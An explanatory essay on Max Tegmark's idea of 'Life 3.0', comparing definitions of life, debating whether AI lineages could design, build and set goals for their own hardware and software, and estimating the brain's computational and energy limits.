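# Whether AI could lead to life that designs its own hardware and software

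## The three stages of life and where the idea comes from

Life 3.0 is the physicist Max Tegmark's name for life that can design its own body as well as its own behaviour. No such life exists yet. Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the term in a 2017 book of the same title, which sorts living things into three stages by how much of themselves they can design. Bacteria design neither their bodies nor their behaviour, people design much of what they know and do, and third-stage life would design its physical form too. Tegmark expected progress in artificial intelligence (AI) to lead to the third stage, and he wrote that many AI researchers thought it might arrive within a century.

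The idea is much older than the name. Writers have proposed versions of it since at least 1863, some with machines as the new form of life and others with rebuilt humans.

### Tegmark's definition of life

Scientists have never agreed on a definition of life. Some definitions require cells, which would exclude all machines. Tegmark wanted a definition that left open whether machines could be alive. In *Will AI Enable the Third Stage of Life on Earth?*, a Scientific American extract from his book, he defines life as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate.

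On this view, the thing that replicates is information. When a bacterium copies its DNA, it arranges another set of existing atoms in the same pattern as the original. *Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) calls the matter the hardware and the pattern the software. In these terms, a living thing is a self-replicating system whose information determines both how it behaves and how its hardware is built.

A definition this broad includes some unexpected things. In *Life in the Universe*, Hawking (1996) similarly defined life as an ordered system that can sustain itself against the tendency to disorder and can reproduce, and he concluded that computer viruses should count as alive.

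### From bacteria to people

Life 1.0, which Tegmark also calls the biological stage, evolves both its hardware and its software. His example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It senses the sugar concentration in the liquid around it and moves using flagella, which are propeller-shaped filaments. If the concentration is lower than it was a couple of seconds ago, the bacterium reverses its flagella and so changes direction. Its DNA specifies this rule, along with the sensor and the flagella. The species learned the rule, rather than the individual bacterium, over many generations in which natural selection favoured the random mutations that helped bacteria to get sugar.

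Life 2.0, the cultural stage, evolves its hardware but designs much of its software, as people do. Tegmark uses "software" to mean all the knowledge and procedures a person uses to process what they sense and decide what to do, from recognising a friend to walking, calculating and telling jokes. A newborn can do none of this. Parents and teachers choose most of what a child learns at first, and later the learner chooses. In Tegmark's terms, a pupil who takes French instead of Spanish is deciding which software module to install, though "design" is a loose word for this, since the pupil has no idea how a brain stores French. In *Life 3.0*, an episode of Arizona State University's Ask Biologist podcast, Tegmark said that he grew up speaking Swedish and then installed English.

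Two numbers support the distinction. DNA stores about a gigabyte, Tegmark writes, while the synapses, the connections between neurons, store about 100 terabytes, a hundred thousand times as much. The first number is easy to check. The human genome is about 3.2 billion base pairs long, and each position holds one of four letters, which takes 2 bits to record:

3.2 billion × 2 bits = 6.4 billion bits = 0.8 gigabytes

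"About a gigabyte" is therefore a fair estimate. Later in the book Tegmark gives 1.6 gigabytes, which counts both copies of the genome that a cell carries, one from each parent. The copies are nearly identical, so the second adds little information. Even 0.8 gigabytes is an upper limit. Hawking thought much of the sequence was redundant or inactive and estimated the useful part at about a hundred million bits, or about 12 megabytes.

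The figure for synapses is much less certain. Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, assumed ten billion neurons storing 100 bits each, or 125 gigabytes in total. That is 1/800 of Tegmark's number, and they warned that their estimate of the brain's power could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000. By their figures, the brain still stores about 150 times as much information as the genome.

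Tegmark concludes that no infant could be born speaking perfect English and ready for college entrance exams, because DNA has no room for the knowledge. His numbers don't establish this, since the 100 terabytes cover everything a brain stores and he does not say how much of that English takes up. Language models whose files fit within a gigabyte can write fluent English. It is safer to conclude that a genome cannot hold a lifetime of learning, which is enough to support the case for Life 2.0.

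Learning is also faster than evolution. Bacteria repeatedly exposed to antibiotics may evolve resistance over many generations, but no individual bacterium changes its behaviour in response. A girl who learns she has a peanut allergy starts avoiding peanuts at once. Speech lets people pass on what they know, so that others still have it after they die, and writing lets them store more than anyone could remember. Tegmark points out that human DNA has not changed dramatically in 50,000 years, while the information in brains, books and computers has grown enormously.

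Hawking had already roughly quantified this contrast. He estimated that the useful information in human DNA had changed by a few million bits over the several million years since our ancestors split from the apes, or about one bit a year. Publishers released about 50,000 new books in English each year, containing around a hundred billion bits. He granted that the great majority of this was garbage, but still estimated that useful information accumulates millions, if not billions, of times faster outside DNA than within it.

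This learning does not change the body much. However well educated they are, people cannot live for a million years, memorise all of Wikipedia or travel in space without a spacecraft. Life 3.0, the technological stage, would design its hardware as well as its software, and Tegmark thinks this would free it from such limits.

He admits that the boundaries between the stages are fuzzy and uses decimals for intermediate cases. He suggests calling mice Life 1.1, because they learn many things but have no language, so most of what a mouse learns dies with it. People might count as 2.1, because they already fit themselves with artificial teeth, artificial knees and pacemakers, though nobody can yet become ten times taller or get a brain a thousand times bigger. If self-design is a matter of degree, as the decimals imply, Life 3.0 could arrive gradually, with no identifiable first example.

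### Earlier versions of the idea

Samuel Butler, the future novelist, spent four years in New Zealand as a young man. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early thinking about machines and evolution, he obtained a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In June 1863, he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, under the name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of "mechanical life", in which usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He predicted that machines would succeed humanity as the dominant form of life, and ended by calling for all of them to be destroyed, though he may not have been serious.

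The sticking point, for Butler, was reproduction. Machinery already helped to make machinery, but people still had to do the rest. In one passage he wrote that this work would always remain in human hands, and a few lines later that machines might develop reproductive organs in the end. He left it there. (The mathematician John von Neumann showed in the 1940s that a self-reproducing machine is possible in principle.)

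The physicist J. D. Bernal started from the human body instead. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), he argued that deliberate redesign would replace evolution as the way bodies change, because intelligence is the more direct method. He described this in detail in what he said should be taken as a fable. After sixty to a hundred and twenty years of ordinary life, a person would have surgery to move the brain into a rigid cylinder, where an artificial heart, lung and digestive system would supply it with blood. Its nerves would connect to sense organs and limbs that the owner could exchange as needed, including organs for detecting radio waves and X-rays. "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end," Bernal wrote. His mechanical man would be Life 3.0 in Tegmark's sense, or close to it, though the story involves no artificial intelligence.

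The mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that such machines would inherit human culture. He argued that culture still depended on living people, but that machines did more of the work of maintaining it every year. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they would pass culture from one generation to the next without needing human genes. He called this a genetic takeover and the world after it "postbiological". The Los Angeles Times (1990), in a report on an artificial life conference, described him as arguing that the takeover was already under way.

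J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, organised that conference, and his paper with Alletta Belin comes closer to Tegmark's scheme than anything before it. They based their argument on the theory of Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a naturalist who believed that animals pass on characteristics acquired during life, so that a giraffe that stretched its neck would have longer-necked young. Lamarck was wrong about giraffes, but Farmer and Belin observed that his theory holds for culture, which changes fast because people pass on what they have learned. They argued that an organism that understood its own genome, whether DNA or computer code, could likewise decide what its offspring needed and rewrite the design accordingly. They called this a "Lamarckian evolution of hardware" and expected it to speed up evolution as much as culture had.

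Hawking's 1996 lecture has the same three-part shape. He expected people to redesign their own DNA first, and thought that self-designing machines might follow, or even replace DNA-based life. Side by side, the three schemes differ mainly in where they put the start of the second stage:

| | First stage | Second stage | Start of second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer and Belin | Darwinian evolution | Cultural evolution | Perhaps 50,000 years ago | Lamarckian evolution of hardware |
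| Hawking | Darwinian phase | External transmission, chiefly in writing | About 10,000 years ago | Self-design, biological or mechanical |
| Tegmark | Life 1.0 | Life 2.0 | About 100,000 years ago | Life 3.0 |

The dates differ because they refer to different things. Hawking was dating recorded history, Farmer and Belin the emergence of language, and Tegmark the arrival of human beings.

Neither the sequence nor the idea that machines might complete it was new in 2017, but Tegmark added a clearer test. His predecessors sorted evolution by how information passes between generations, whereas he sorts living things by whether they can design their own software and hardware. He can therefore grade a mouse or a woman with a pacemaker, and others can ask how much of its own software and hardware a particular AI system can design. He also tied the third stage to research already under way and to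 a disagreement among the researchers doing it.

### The camps, and three questions

Tegmark sorts the main parties to that quarrel into three camps. Techno-skeptics, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the AI researcher Andrew Ng, think superhuman machines are so hard to build that they will not appear for hundreds of years, and that worrying about them now is silly. Digital utopians, among whom Tegmark counts Moravec and the Google co-founder Larry Page, see digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and expect it to turn out well if people leave it free. Members of the beneficial-AI movement, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, think human-level AI is a real possibility this century and that a good outcome will require safety research, which should start now. Tegmark uses "human-level AI" to mean AI that can match people on any cognitive task.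 He is a party to the dispute himself, having co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014, which set out to bring AI-safety research into the mainstream.

Tegmark says the controversy comes down to two questions: when Life 3.0 will happen, if ever, and what it will mean for humanity. The first includes the question of whether such life is possible at all, which is a matter of physics and engineering. It depends on whether matter other than living tissue can do the thinking, and on whether a machine can design and build its own successor. Such life could be possible even if it is a long way off. When Brooks told Tegmark in 2014 that he was 100 per cent sure it would not happen in Tegmark's lifetime, he was making a claim about timing, and someone who thought such machines possible could agree with him.

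When Life 3.0 might come depends on rates of progress, which physics is of little help in predicting. Whether it matters depends on how it would affect the people already here and how much they can usefully do beforehand. These questions of timing and importance are the easiest to confuse. Ng has compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which treats a late arrival as a reason not to care. Farmer and Belin also thought the event was fifty to a hundred years away when they wrote, but they concluded that people had to start shaping artificial life at once, because self-reproducing war machines might be impossible to dismantle once in place.

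## What counts as life that designs itself

To judge whether Life 3.0 is possible, or how near it is, we need to know what counts as "life that designs its own hardware and software." A loose reading of the phrase already includes a patient with a pacemaker, but a strict one might exclude a machine that designed and built a better machine, since the first machine would itself be unchanged.

### Three definitions of life and six cases

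Most biologists work without a definition of life, though many exist. Stepney (2025) mentions a survey that compared 123 definitions in *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a review of attempts to create life inside computers. Mariscal thinks there may be thousands, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Life*. Two of these definitions differ from Tegmark's in ways that matter for machines.

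The best-known definition of life comes from a committee that NASA assembled in 1994 to think about life on other worlds, which proposed that life is "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". A population can evolve in this sense if its members reproduce, vary and pass on their variations, and if some variations help them survive and have offspring. According to *Q&A: Life, synthetic biology and risk*, the committee used "self-sustaining" to mean that a living thing must not rely on an intelligent being, such as a gardener or a keeper, to provide for it. It can still need food. People often credit the wording to Gerald Joyce of the Scripps Research Institute. Mullen, introducing an interview with Joyce on NASA's astrobiology website, gives the definition without the word "chemical". The omission matters because no other word in the definition plainly rules out a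 machine.

In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela instead defined life in terms of the single organism. They proposed that a living thing is a system that continually produces its own parts, which they called autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production. A cell, for example, constantly breaks down its own molecules and makes new ones, including the enzymes that drive these reactions and the membrane that holds the cell together. Luisi (2015), in *What is life for science?*, lists Varela's three tests: the system makes its own boundary, reactions inside it regenerate its components, and the system produces this network of reactions. The tests don't include reproduction, which Luisi considers something living things can do because they are already alive, and which babies and very old people cannot do.

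Tegmark's definition requires neither chemistry nor self-repair nor natural selection. The three definitions give different answers in most of the difficult cases:

| | Tegmark: retains complexity and replicates | NASA: self-sustaining, chemical, capable of Darwinian evolution | Autopoiesis: produces its own parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virus | Yes, inside a host cell | Disputed: viruses evolve, but a host cell does most of the work | No |
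| Mule | Doubtful: its cells replicate, but it does not | Disputed: a mule is sterile, but its genes come from evolving populations | Yes |
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Computer virus | Yes, on a running computer | No, because it is not chemical | No |
| Automated factory that builds copies of itself | Yes | No, on the usual reading of "chemical" | Perhaps, if it renews all its own parts |

The mule has been the most troublesome case for the NASA definition. Critics point out that a mule cannot reproduce and so cannot evolve, which would absurdly mean that it is not alive. Chodasewicz (2013), in *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life*, replies that populations evolve, not individuals. Natural selection depends on some members of a population leaving no offspring, so a failure to breed cannot show that an animal was never alive. He would count as living any self-sustaining object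 that belongs to a set capable of Darwinian evolution, and a mule belongs because it shares its genes with horses and donkeys. He also describes the answer favoured by the biologist Eörs Szathmáry, that some things that can evolve, such as viruses and replicating programs, are not alive, and some living things, such as mules, cannot evolve. Either answer would also defend Tegmark's definition against the mule objection.

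The factory raises the more relevant question of whether a living thing must be able to evolve. According to Stepney, the chemist Steven Benner argues that the NASA definition suits only natural life, because engineers could build a living thing that had no need to evolve. Life 3.0 would be the extreme case because it would change by design, and the NASA definition might exclude it for that reason. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* mentions a stricter suggestion, that a living thing must also have an evolutionary history, which would mean that nobody could build one from scratch, whatever it could do. Maturana's own version of autopoiesis would probably exclude the factory too, since he insisted that the parts be molecules.

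In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review of Tegmark's book for Physics Today, the physicist Keating (2018) complained that Tegmark's definition of life gets even easy cases wrong. Keating thought it was not obvious how a bacterium would qualify, whereas an electronic thermostat should, because it clearly processes information. This is a misreading. Tegmark requires replication, a condition Keating's own paraphrase includes, and bacteria replicate while thermostats do not.

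A better objection is that Tegmark does not ask who does the copying. In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) offers a test to tell an object that reproduces itself from one that its surroundings copy. The test is for objects in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state according to fixed rules. A self-reproducing object has a code and a machine, which an experimenter can tell apart by altering them. Offspring inherit a change to the code but not a change to the machine, because the code specifies a new machine. The object reproduces itself only if it multiplies, its machine can be worked out from its code, and removing the machine stops the copying. A pattern in which every "on" cell switches on its neighbours spreads quickly but fails the test.

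The test is mathematical, but it carries over fairly well to AI. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. An engineer can copy the file that holds them to a thousand servers, and any change to the numbers will appear in every copy. But the servers do the copying, as they would for any other file. A computer virus comes closer because it contains instructions for spreading itself, but it has none for building a computer. To reproduce itself in the full sense, an AI system would have to make the hardware too.

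### Do living things have software?

Leonardo Impett, reviewing *Life 3.0* in New Left Review, objected to the split between hardware and software on which Tegmark's three stages depend. He argued that today's computers separate the two completely, and that Tegmark treats brains as if they were built the same way. Tegmark also gives the stages version numbers, like software. If brains have no separable software, then "evolved hardware, designed software" is a poor description of people.

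In *The hardware is the software*, the physicists Laydevant, Wright and colleagues (2023) argue that the physics of a brain shapes what it does, and that there is no separate program for it to run. They imagine creatures on a distant planet that evolved to think with laser light. Light can carry information over long distances using little energy, whereas a human brain uses about 35 times as much energy for communication as for computation. The creatures' brains would therefore have a different structure, and their thoughts would probably differ too. The physicists see a weaker version of this in computers, where large neural networks succeeded partly because existing graphics chips happened to be very good at multiplying matrices.

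Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes the same case for the cell. A computer exists before anyone loads a program onto it. In a cell, the program is the DNA, which specifies the enzymes that read and copy it, so removing the program would not leave a working machine. The enzymes work only once they have folded into the right shape, which depends on physics and on conditions throughout the cell as well as on the DNA.

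The best reply is that Tegmark's stages require a difference between changing what a body has learned and changing what kind of body it is, not software that can be separated from hardware. A girl who learns French alters her synapses, which are, strictly speaking, hardware. But she can forget French and learn Spanish with the same kind of body, and she cannot decide to grow a second brain. Tegmark is asking how much of itself a living thing can change on purpose, and that question makes sense even if everything it changes is physical.

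The critics leave room for a distinction between software and hardware. Jaeger grants that the symbolic and physical sides of an organism "may be distinguishable conceptually" even though nobody can separate them. Laydevant and colleagues end by asking neuroscientists for principles of intelligence that would hold in any hardware, a request that would make little sense if thinking depended entirely on the material. Stepney gives the genetic code as an example from biology. It could have matched DNA sequences to different amino acids, so chemistry alone does not determine it, and the informational level of life is in a sense like a virtual machine, a computer that exists only as a program running on another computer.

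The reply has a drawback because it gives up a sharp boundary between hardware and software. Under Doubrovinski's test, a person's code is their DNA, because that is what their children inherit, and their knowledge of French is part of the machine, whereas Tegmark classes French as software. Tegmark's phrase about installing a language module also suggests that someone could copy the module into another person's head, which nobody can do. Impett's objection therefore applies to the description of Life 2.0. It applies much less to Life 3.0, at least if Life 3.0 runs on digital computers, because engineers deliberately build those with separate hardware and software.

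### Designing, choosing the goal and building

An architect designs a hospital even though the city council decides what it is for and a construction firm builds it. If "designs" means only this in Tegmark's definition, a machine could design its own hardware while people told it what to aim for and built the result. But Tegmark also describes Life 3.0 in the Scientific American extract as "the master of its own destiny", which does not fit a machine that has to design whatever people ask for.

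People still mostly set the aims when AI improves AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen et al., 2026) surveys the methods by which AI systems now improve themselves. Each method needs a signal that replaces a person's judgment of whether a change was an improvement. The most reliable signals are formal checks, in which a program can establish that an answer is correct, and the least reliable are a model's assessments of its own work. Systems have improved most where the signals are most reliable. There is no formal check for deciding which research is worth doing, and this bottleneck keeps people involved.

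Jaeger thinks that current kinds of AI can never choose their own goals. He argues that because an organism makes itself, it has a goal that nobody gave it, which is to stay alive. A bacterium pursues that goal when it swims towards food, which makes it an agent even though it has no thoughts or intentions. An algorithm does not make itself, since people supply its instructions, data, objective and hardware, so it always acts on somebody's behalf. Some programs can select their own tasks, but only within limits that people set. In his view, larger models would not change this, because agency depends on how a system is organised and not on its size. He would drop the term "AI agent".

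This is largely right about where today's systems get their objectives, but less convincing as a claim about where any system must get them. Evolution gave people hunger and fear, yet we don't conclude that people eat on evolution's behalf. Jaeger would answer that an organism's goals arise from its own self-production, whatever its ancestry. But if self-production is what makes goals a system's own, machines that mined, refined, manufactured and repaired everything they were made of would seem to qualify.

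Jaeger also argues, drawing on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, that programs run in isolation from the physical details of their hardware, so a program can only imitate self-production, and the imitation will always be incomplete. Stepney reports that researchers remain divided over this. Maturana and Varela's original proposal included a computer model of autopoiesis, and others have since got it to work. She also describes a view on which agency comes in degrees, and a system has more of it the less outside control it needs. On that view, an AI system that needs only a request for a faster chip has more agency than one that needs the circuit diagram.

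Even if Jaeger is right, his conclusion concerns goals. A system with no agency in his sense might still be excellent at designing chips, robots or better versions of its own program.

Building hardware is a separate requirement from designing it. Tegmark's summary of the third stage mentions only design, but his definition of life includes replication, and a machine that cannot get its hardware built cannot replicate. If people have to build it, the machine depends on them much as a virus depends on its host cell. Requiring the machine to make everything from nothing would be unreasonable, since even animals have to eat. The NASA committee's idea of a keeper is a sensible place to draw the line. A self-designing machine may take in ore and sunlight and still qualify, but not if it needs technicians to replace its broken parts, because they would be its keepers.

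### Whose design is it?

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. Anthropic's model Claude writes most of the company's code, but this work improves the next model rather than the one writing the code, and people at Anthropic decide what counts as better. Salvaggio points out that what a system can do by itself depends on where one draws its boundary. The model alone needs a great deal of outside help, while the company, including its staff, already improves itself, as companies have always done.

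The narrowest definition counts only an individual that redesigns itself. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, says this was the original meaning of "recursive self-improvement". When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about it in 2008, he meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on, but people now use the term for any AI that automates AI research. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, a post on an online forum, separates an "easy" version, in which AI researchers develop other, better AIs, from a "hard" one, in which an AI creates a more efficient version of itself with the same memories and goals. *recursive self improvement is three different things* describes a more modest kind, in which better tools around a model give it new abilities while the model itself stays the same.

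If "its own" means the individual's own, very little will ever qualify. A machine that designed a far better successor would not qualify, because it would have redesigned something other than itself. Humans would have trouble qualifying even as Life 2.0, because other people choose so much of a child's education.

The broadest definition counts a whole civilisation as the life that designs itself. Axios' *Life's third act* (2017) summarised Tegmark's third stage this way, as people and their intelligent machines together improving human bodies from one generation to the next. Tegmark's remark that people might count as Life 2.1 relies on a similar idea. Few people with artificial knees designed them, so the "we" who perform these upgrades must be humanity as a whole. But this definition makes the third stage too easy to reach. Humanity designs computers and their software, so if computers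 are part of the civilisation, it has been designing much of its own hardware for decades.

The more useful unit is the lineage, which here means a series of systems in which each designs the next. It also fits the earlier stages, because Life 1.0 evolves and individuals cannot evolve. *The essence of life* criticises the NASA definition for overlooking this and combining self-sustenance, which applies to individuals, with evolution, which applies to lineages. Tegmark's scheme has the same fault, and reading "its own" as "its lineage's own" largely repairs it. A machine that designs its successor then counts, but designing some other kind of product is not reproduction. Since life, for Tegmark, replicates information, a successor should inherit much of what its designer knew or could do, including the ability to design a successor.

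### Four borderline cases

A pacemaker is designed hardware inside an evolved body. Stepney classes people with prostheses as a form of artificial life, along with genetically engineered organisms, because human skill has modified something that was already alive. Engineers design the pacemaker and a company builds it. The patient agrees on what it is for but does none of the engineering. The device changes one body in one respect but not the human lineage, because the patient's children will not inherit it.

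An edited human embryo is a stronger case. The edit alters what Doubrovinski calls the code, and later generations can inherit it if it reaches the cells that produce eggs or sperm. Humans are then redesigning human bodies, so the lineage is redesigning its own hardware. The embryo grows by itself, so nobody needs a factory to build it. The future child can't choose the goal, but if the lineage counts as the life that designs itself, the parents and scientists can choose it. The case still falls well short of Life 3.0 because the change is so small. Changing one gene leaves nearly all of the body as evolution made it, and to go much further the designers would have to know what thousands of genes do in combination.

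A model that writes its successor's code has roughly the opposite strengths. It may do much of the software design, and the result may be a true successor. But if people choose the objective, supply the chips and decide whether to release the new model, the lineage is designing only its software, and doing so for someone else's purposes.

AI systems already do some of the work of designing chips to people's specifications. Whether this counts as self-design depends largely on where the chip is used. An AI that designs a chip for a washing machine has designed hardware, but not its own. If the AI's successors run on the chip, the lineage has designed part of its own hardware, though the engineering may be the same. In both cases, people decided what the chip should do, and a factory that the AI does not control made it.

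### Conditions for full Life 3.0

A system, or a lineage of systems, would be Life 3.0 in the full sense if it met six conditions:

1. **Replication.** It lasts, keeps its complexity and produces further systems that carry its information.
2. **Software.** It designs most of the knowledge and procedures that determine its behaviour.
3. **Hardware.** It designs most of its physical form, including the parts that do its thinking.
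4. **Building.** It can turn its designs into working hardware and keep that hardware running, using outside materials and energy but no human keepers.
5. **Goals.** It decides what its redesigns are meant to achieve, without people setting the aim each time.
6. **Succession.** Its successors can do all of this again.

The conditions on building and goals make this definition stricter than Tegmark's one-line summary. Without them, Life 3.0 would include machines that design their successors while people choose the goals and run the factories. That weaker version would be easier to reach, and people could stop it by refusing to build the next generation. All six conditions come in degrees, and machines could meet them in any order, so asking how fully a system meets each one is more informative than asking whether it is Life 3.0.

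Even if biologists reserved the word "life" for chemical systems and everyone called the machines something else, researchers could still find out whether the machines design their own chips, whether they can repair their factories and who chooses their goals. Scientists have changed their vocabulary before when it got in the way. *Defining Lyfe in the Universe* argues that the usual definitions could lead astronomers to overlook things worth finding, and it uses "lyfe" for a broader class. Mariscal notes that philosophers who doubt that life is a single category could speak of "metabolic life" and "evolutionary life" instead.

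Calling a self-designing machine alive would not by itself settle how people should treat it. People kill bacteria, which are alive, whenever they clean a kitchen, and Mariscal observes that in many discussions, life has value only when it comes with something else, such as sentience. Whether a machine could be conscious is a separate question from whether it can design and build its successor.

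## The argument that AI could free life from biological limits

Tegmark does not set his argument out as a list, but it comes to four premises:

1. Intelligence is information processing, and it does not depend on the material that does the processing.
2. The limits on how long living things last, how much they remember, how fast they think and how big their brains grow come from the way bodies evolved, and physics allows far more.
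3. AI can come to do the work of designing and building both AI and the hardware it runs on.
4. A system that can do this can leave the biological limits behind.

If all four are true, AI could lead to life without those limits. The argument includes no date and no claim that the result would be good.

### Premise 1: intelligence does not depend on its material

Substrate independence is the claim that the same information processing can run on different physical materials. Adleman (2024), in *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, illustrates this for storage with Hamlet's soliloquy, which exists as letters in books, as ones and zeros in computers, and in people's brains in a form scientists don't yet understand. Computation is harder than storage because the material has to change in the right way as well as hold a pattern.

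Adding two binary digits shows how two very different materials can do this. The left digit of the answer is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and the right digit is 1 only if exactly one of them is:

| First input | Second input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 00 |
| 0 | 1 | 01 |
| 1 | 0 | 01 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 (binary for two) |

On a chip, a high voltage stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. An engineer gets the left digit by putting two transistors in a row. Each passes current only when its input is high, so current reaches the far end only if both inputs are 1. For the right digit, the engineer arranges more transistors like the pair of switches that control a staircase light, so current gets through when exactly one input is 1.

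A plumber could build the same adder out of pipes. Water pressure stands for 1 and no pressure for 0, and valves that open under pressure replace the transistors. Two valves in a row give the left digit, and the staircase arrangement gives the right one. With pressure on both inputs, water comes out of the left pipe only, which reads as 10, the same result the chip gives.

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd points out that three simple operations, AND, NOT and one that copies a bit, are enough to build any function of ones and zeros. He defines them without specifying what physical system performs them. A large enough system of water pipes could therefore run any program that a chip can run, though it would be extremely slow and prone to leaks. The material affects a computation's speed, energy use and reliability, but not its answer.

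*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) describes a similar project that simulated a real chip, the old 6502 microprocessor, transistor by transistor on a newer computer. The original chip ran at about a million cycles a second. The simulation ran at about a thousand, on a machine that ran at about a billion.

These examples show that computation is substrate-independent, but they don't support the other claim Premise 1 needs, that intelligence is a kind of computation. Carlsmith assumes this for the sake of his estimates. The usual argument for it is that a brain is ordinary matter obeying physical laws, and a computer could in principle calculate what such matter will do.

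The philosopher John Searle was the best-known opponent of this view. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for handling Chinese characters. The man uses the rules to answer written questions from people outside as well as a native speaker would, yet he understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. He thought that brains produce minds through their biology, a position he called biological naturalism, and that a simulated brain would not think, just as a simulated storm would not get anyone wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends the related view that consciousness probably depends on being alive, because the brain's most basic function is to keep a body alive and feelings are closely tied to that function.

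Searle's and Seth's doubts are mainly about consciousness and understanding, but premise 1 requires only ability. Searle's thought experiment depends on the room giving perfect answers. Seth distinguishes intelligence from consciousness and thinks machines could become much more intelligent without feeling anything. The storm comparison is also weaker when applied to ability. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator gives real sums, and when AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, finds a winning move, it wins an actual game. Likewise, a factory can make a chip whether or not its designer understood the specification. The whole argument is consistent with a world of self-designing machines that feel nothing, though that might change what people thought of the outcome.

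Embodied cognition is a more direct challenge because it concerns what a program without a body could do. Researchers in this tradition argue that the body and its surroundings contribute to thinking along with the brain. Around 1990, the engineer Tad McGeer built a two-legged walker with no motor or computer, which could walk down a gentle slope because of the shape and weight of its legs. The techno-skeptic Rodney Brooks made his name with robots that reacted directly to what they sensed instead of planning from an internal map. If human intelligence relies this much on a body, a program in a data centre may lack something important.

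This is a reason to give the machine a body, but it doesn't show that the body must be alive, since McGeer's walker was mechanical. It also suggests that a system trained mainly on text might learn mathematics more easily than pump repair, and a self-designing lineage would need to learn both.

Carlsmith also raises the possibility that the brain relies on continuous electrical or chemical processes that are easy for a cell but take a digital computer a great deal of computation to imitate. Premise 1 would then be true but of little practical use. How much computation a brain does, and what resources that takes, is therefore a question for premise 2.

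### Premise 2: physics allows far more than biology

The table below compares the human brain with the graphics chip Carlsmith uses, the V100 from 2017. Newer chips do much more arithmetic, though their clocks are not much faster.

| | Human brain | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second, in the fastest nerve fibres | About 200 million metres a second, in a cable |
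| Switching rate | 0.1 to 1 impulses a second for an average neuron | About 1 billion clock ticks a second (V100) |
| Memory | About 100 terabytes by Tegmark's estimate, which is very uncertain | About 32 gigabytes on the V100, but a few large disk drives hold 100 terabytes |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 300 watts (V100) |

Computers are far faster than the brain, and they also have an advantage in memory because anyone can add another disk drive. The brain's main advantage is its low power use. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) notes that a supercomputer running a "realistic" simulation for the Blue Brain Project used about 400,000 watts.

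The brain's energy supply limits its speed, so a faster brain would need more food. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calculates that if neurons fired more than about three times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith lists other constraints that evolution faced and engineers mostly do not. The brain has to fit in a skull, grow and maintain itself, develop from a small genome, and work with slow and unreliable parts. Evolution also cannot start again from scratch. Carlsmith cites Moravec's remark that animals seem to be stuck with neurons that signal by releasing chemicals, a primitive method that even free-swimming bacteria use.

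Lifespan is a slightly different case, because computers wear out sooner than people do and chips don't heal themselves. But the information on a computer can last, because someone can copy it to a new machine before the old one fails. Nobody can do this with a person's memories. Tegmark defines life by its pattern rather than its matter, so under his definition a lineage of machines could outlast any biological body, as long as something kept making new hardware.

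How much further physics would let a thinking machine go depends partly on energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum cost. A bit that could have been 0 or 1 ends up as 0 either way, so nobody can recover its earlier value from the memory. But the laws of motion never merge two histories into one, so the lost distinction has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The least energy needed is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to:

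1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

A watt is a joule a second, so the brain's 20 watts would pay for at most:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second

Experimenters confirmed the limit in 2012, according to *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021).

Estimates of what the brain actually does are much lower. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second would plausibly be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought 10¹⁵ would probably be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Landauer's limit is about 70,000 times the top of his range and 7 million times his middle figure.

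One recent estimate would leave much less room. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's maximum at 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits. This would require at least 2.37 watts, and the brain has only about 3 watts for computing and communication, so it would be running almost at the physical limit. The energy that single events in the brain use makes this hard to believe:

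| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| One transistor switching | 10⁻¹⁷ | About 3,500 |
| A synapse acquiring one bit | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | About 7 million |
| One nerve impulse | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | About 8 billion |

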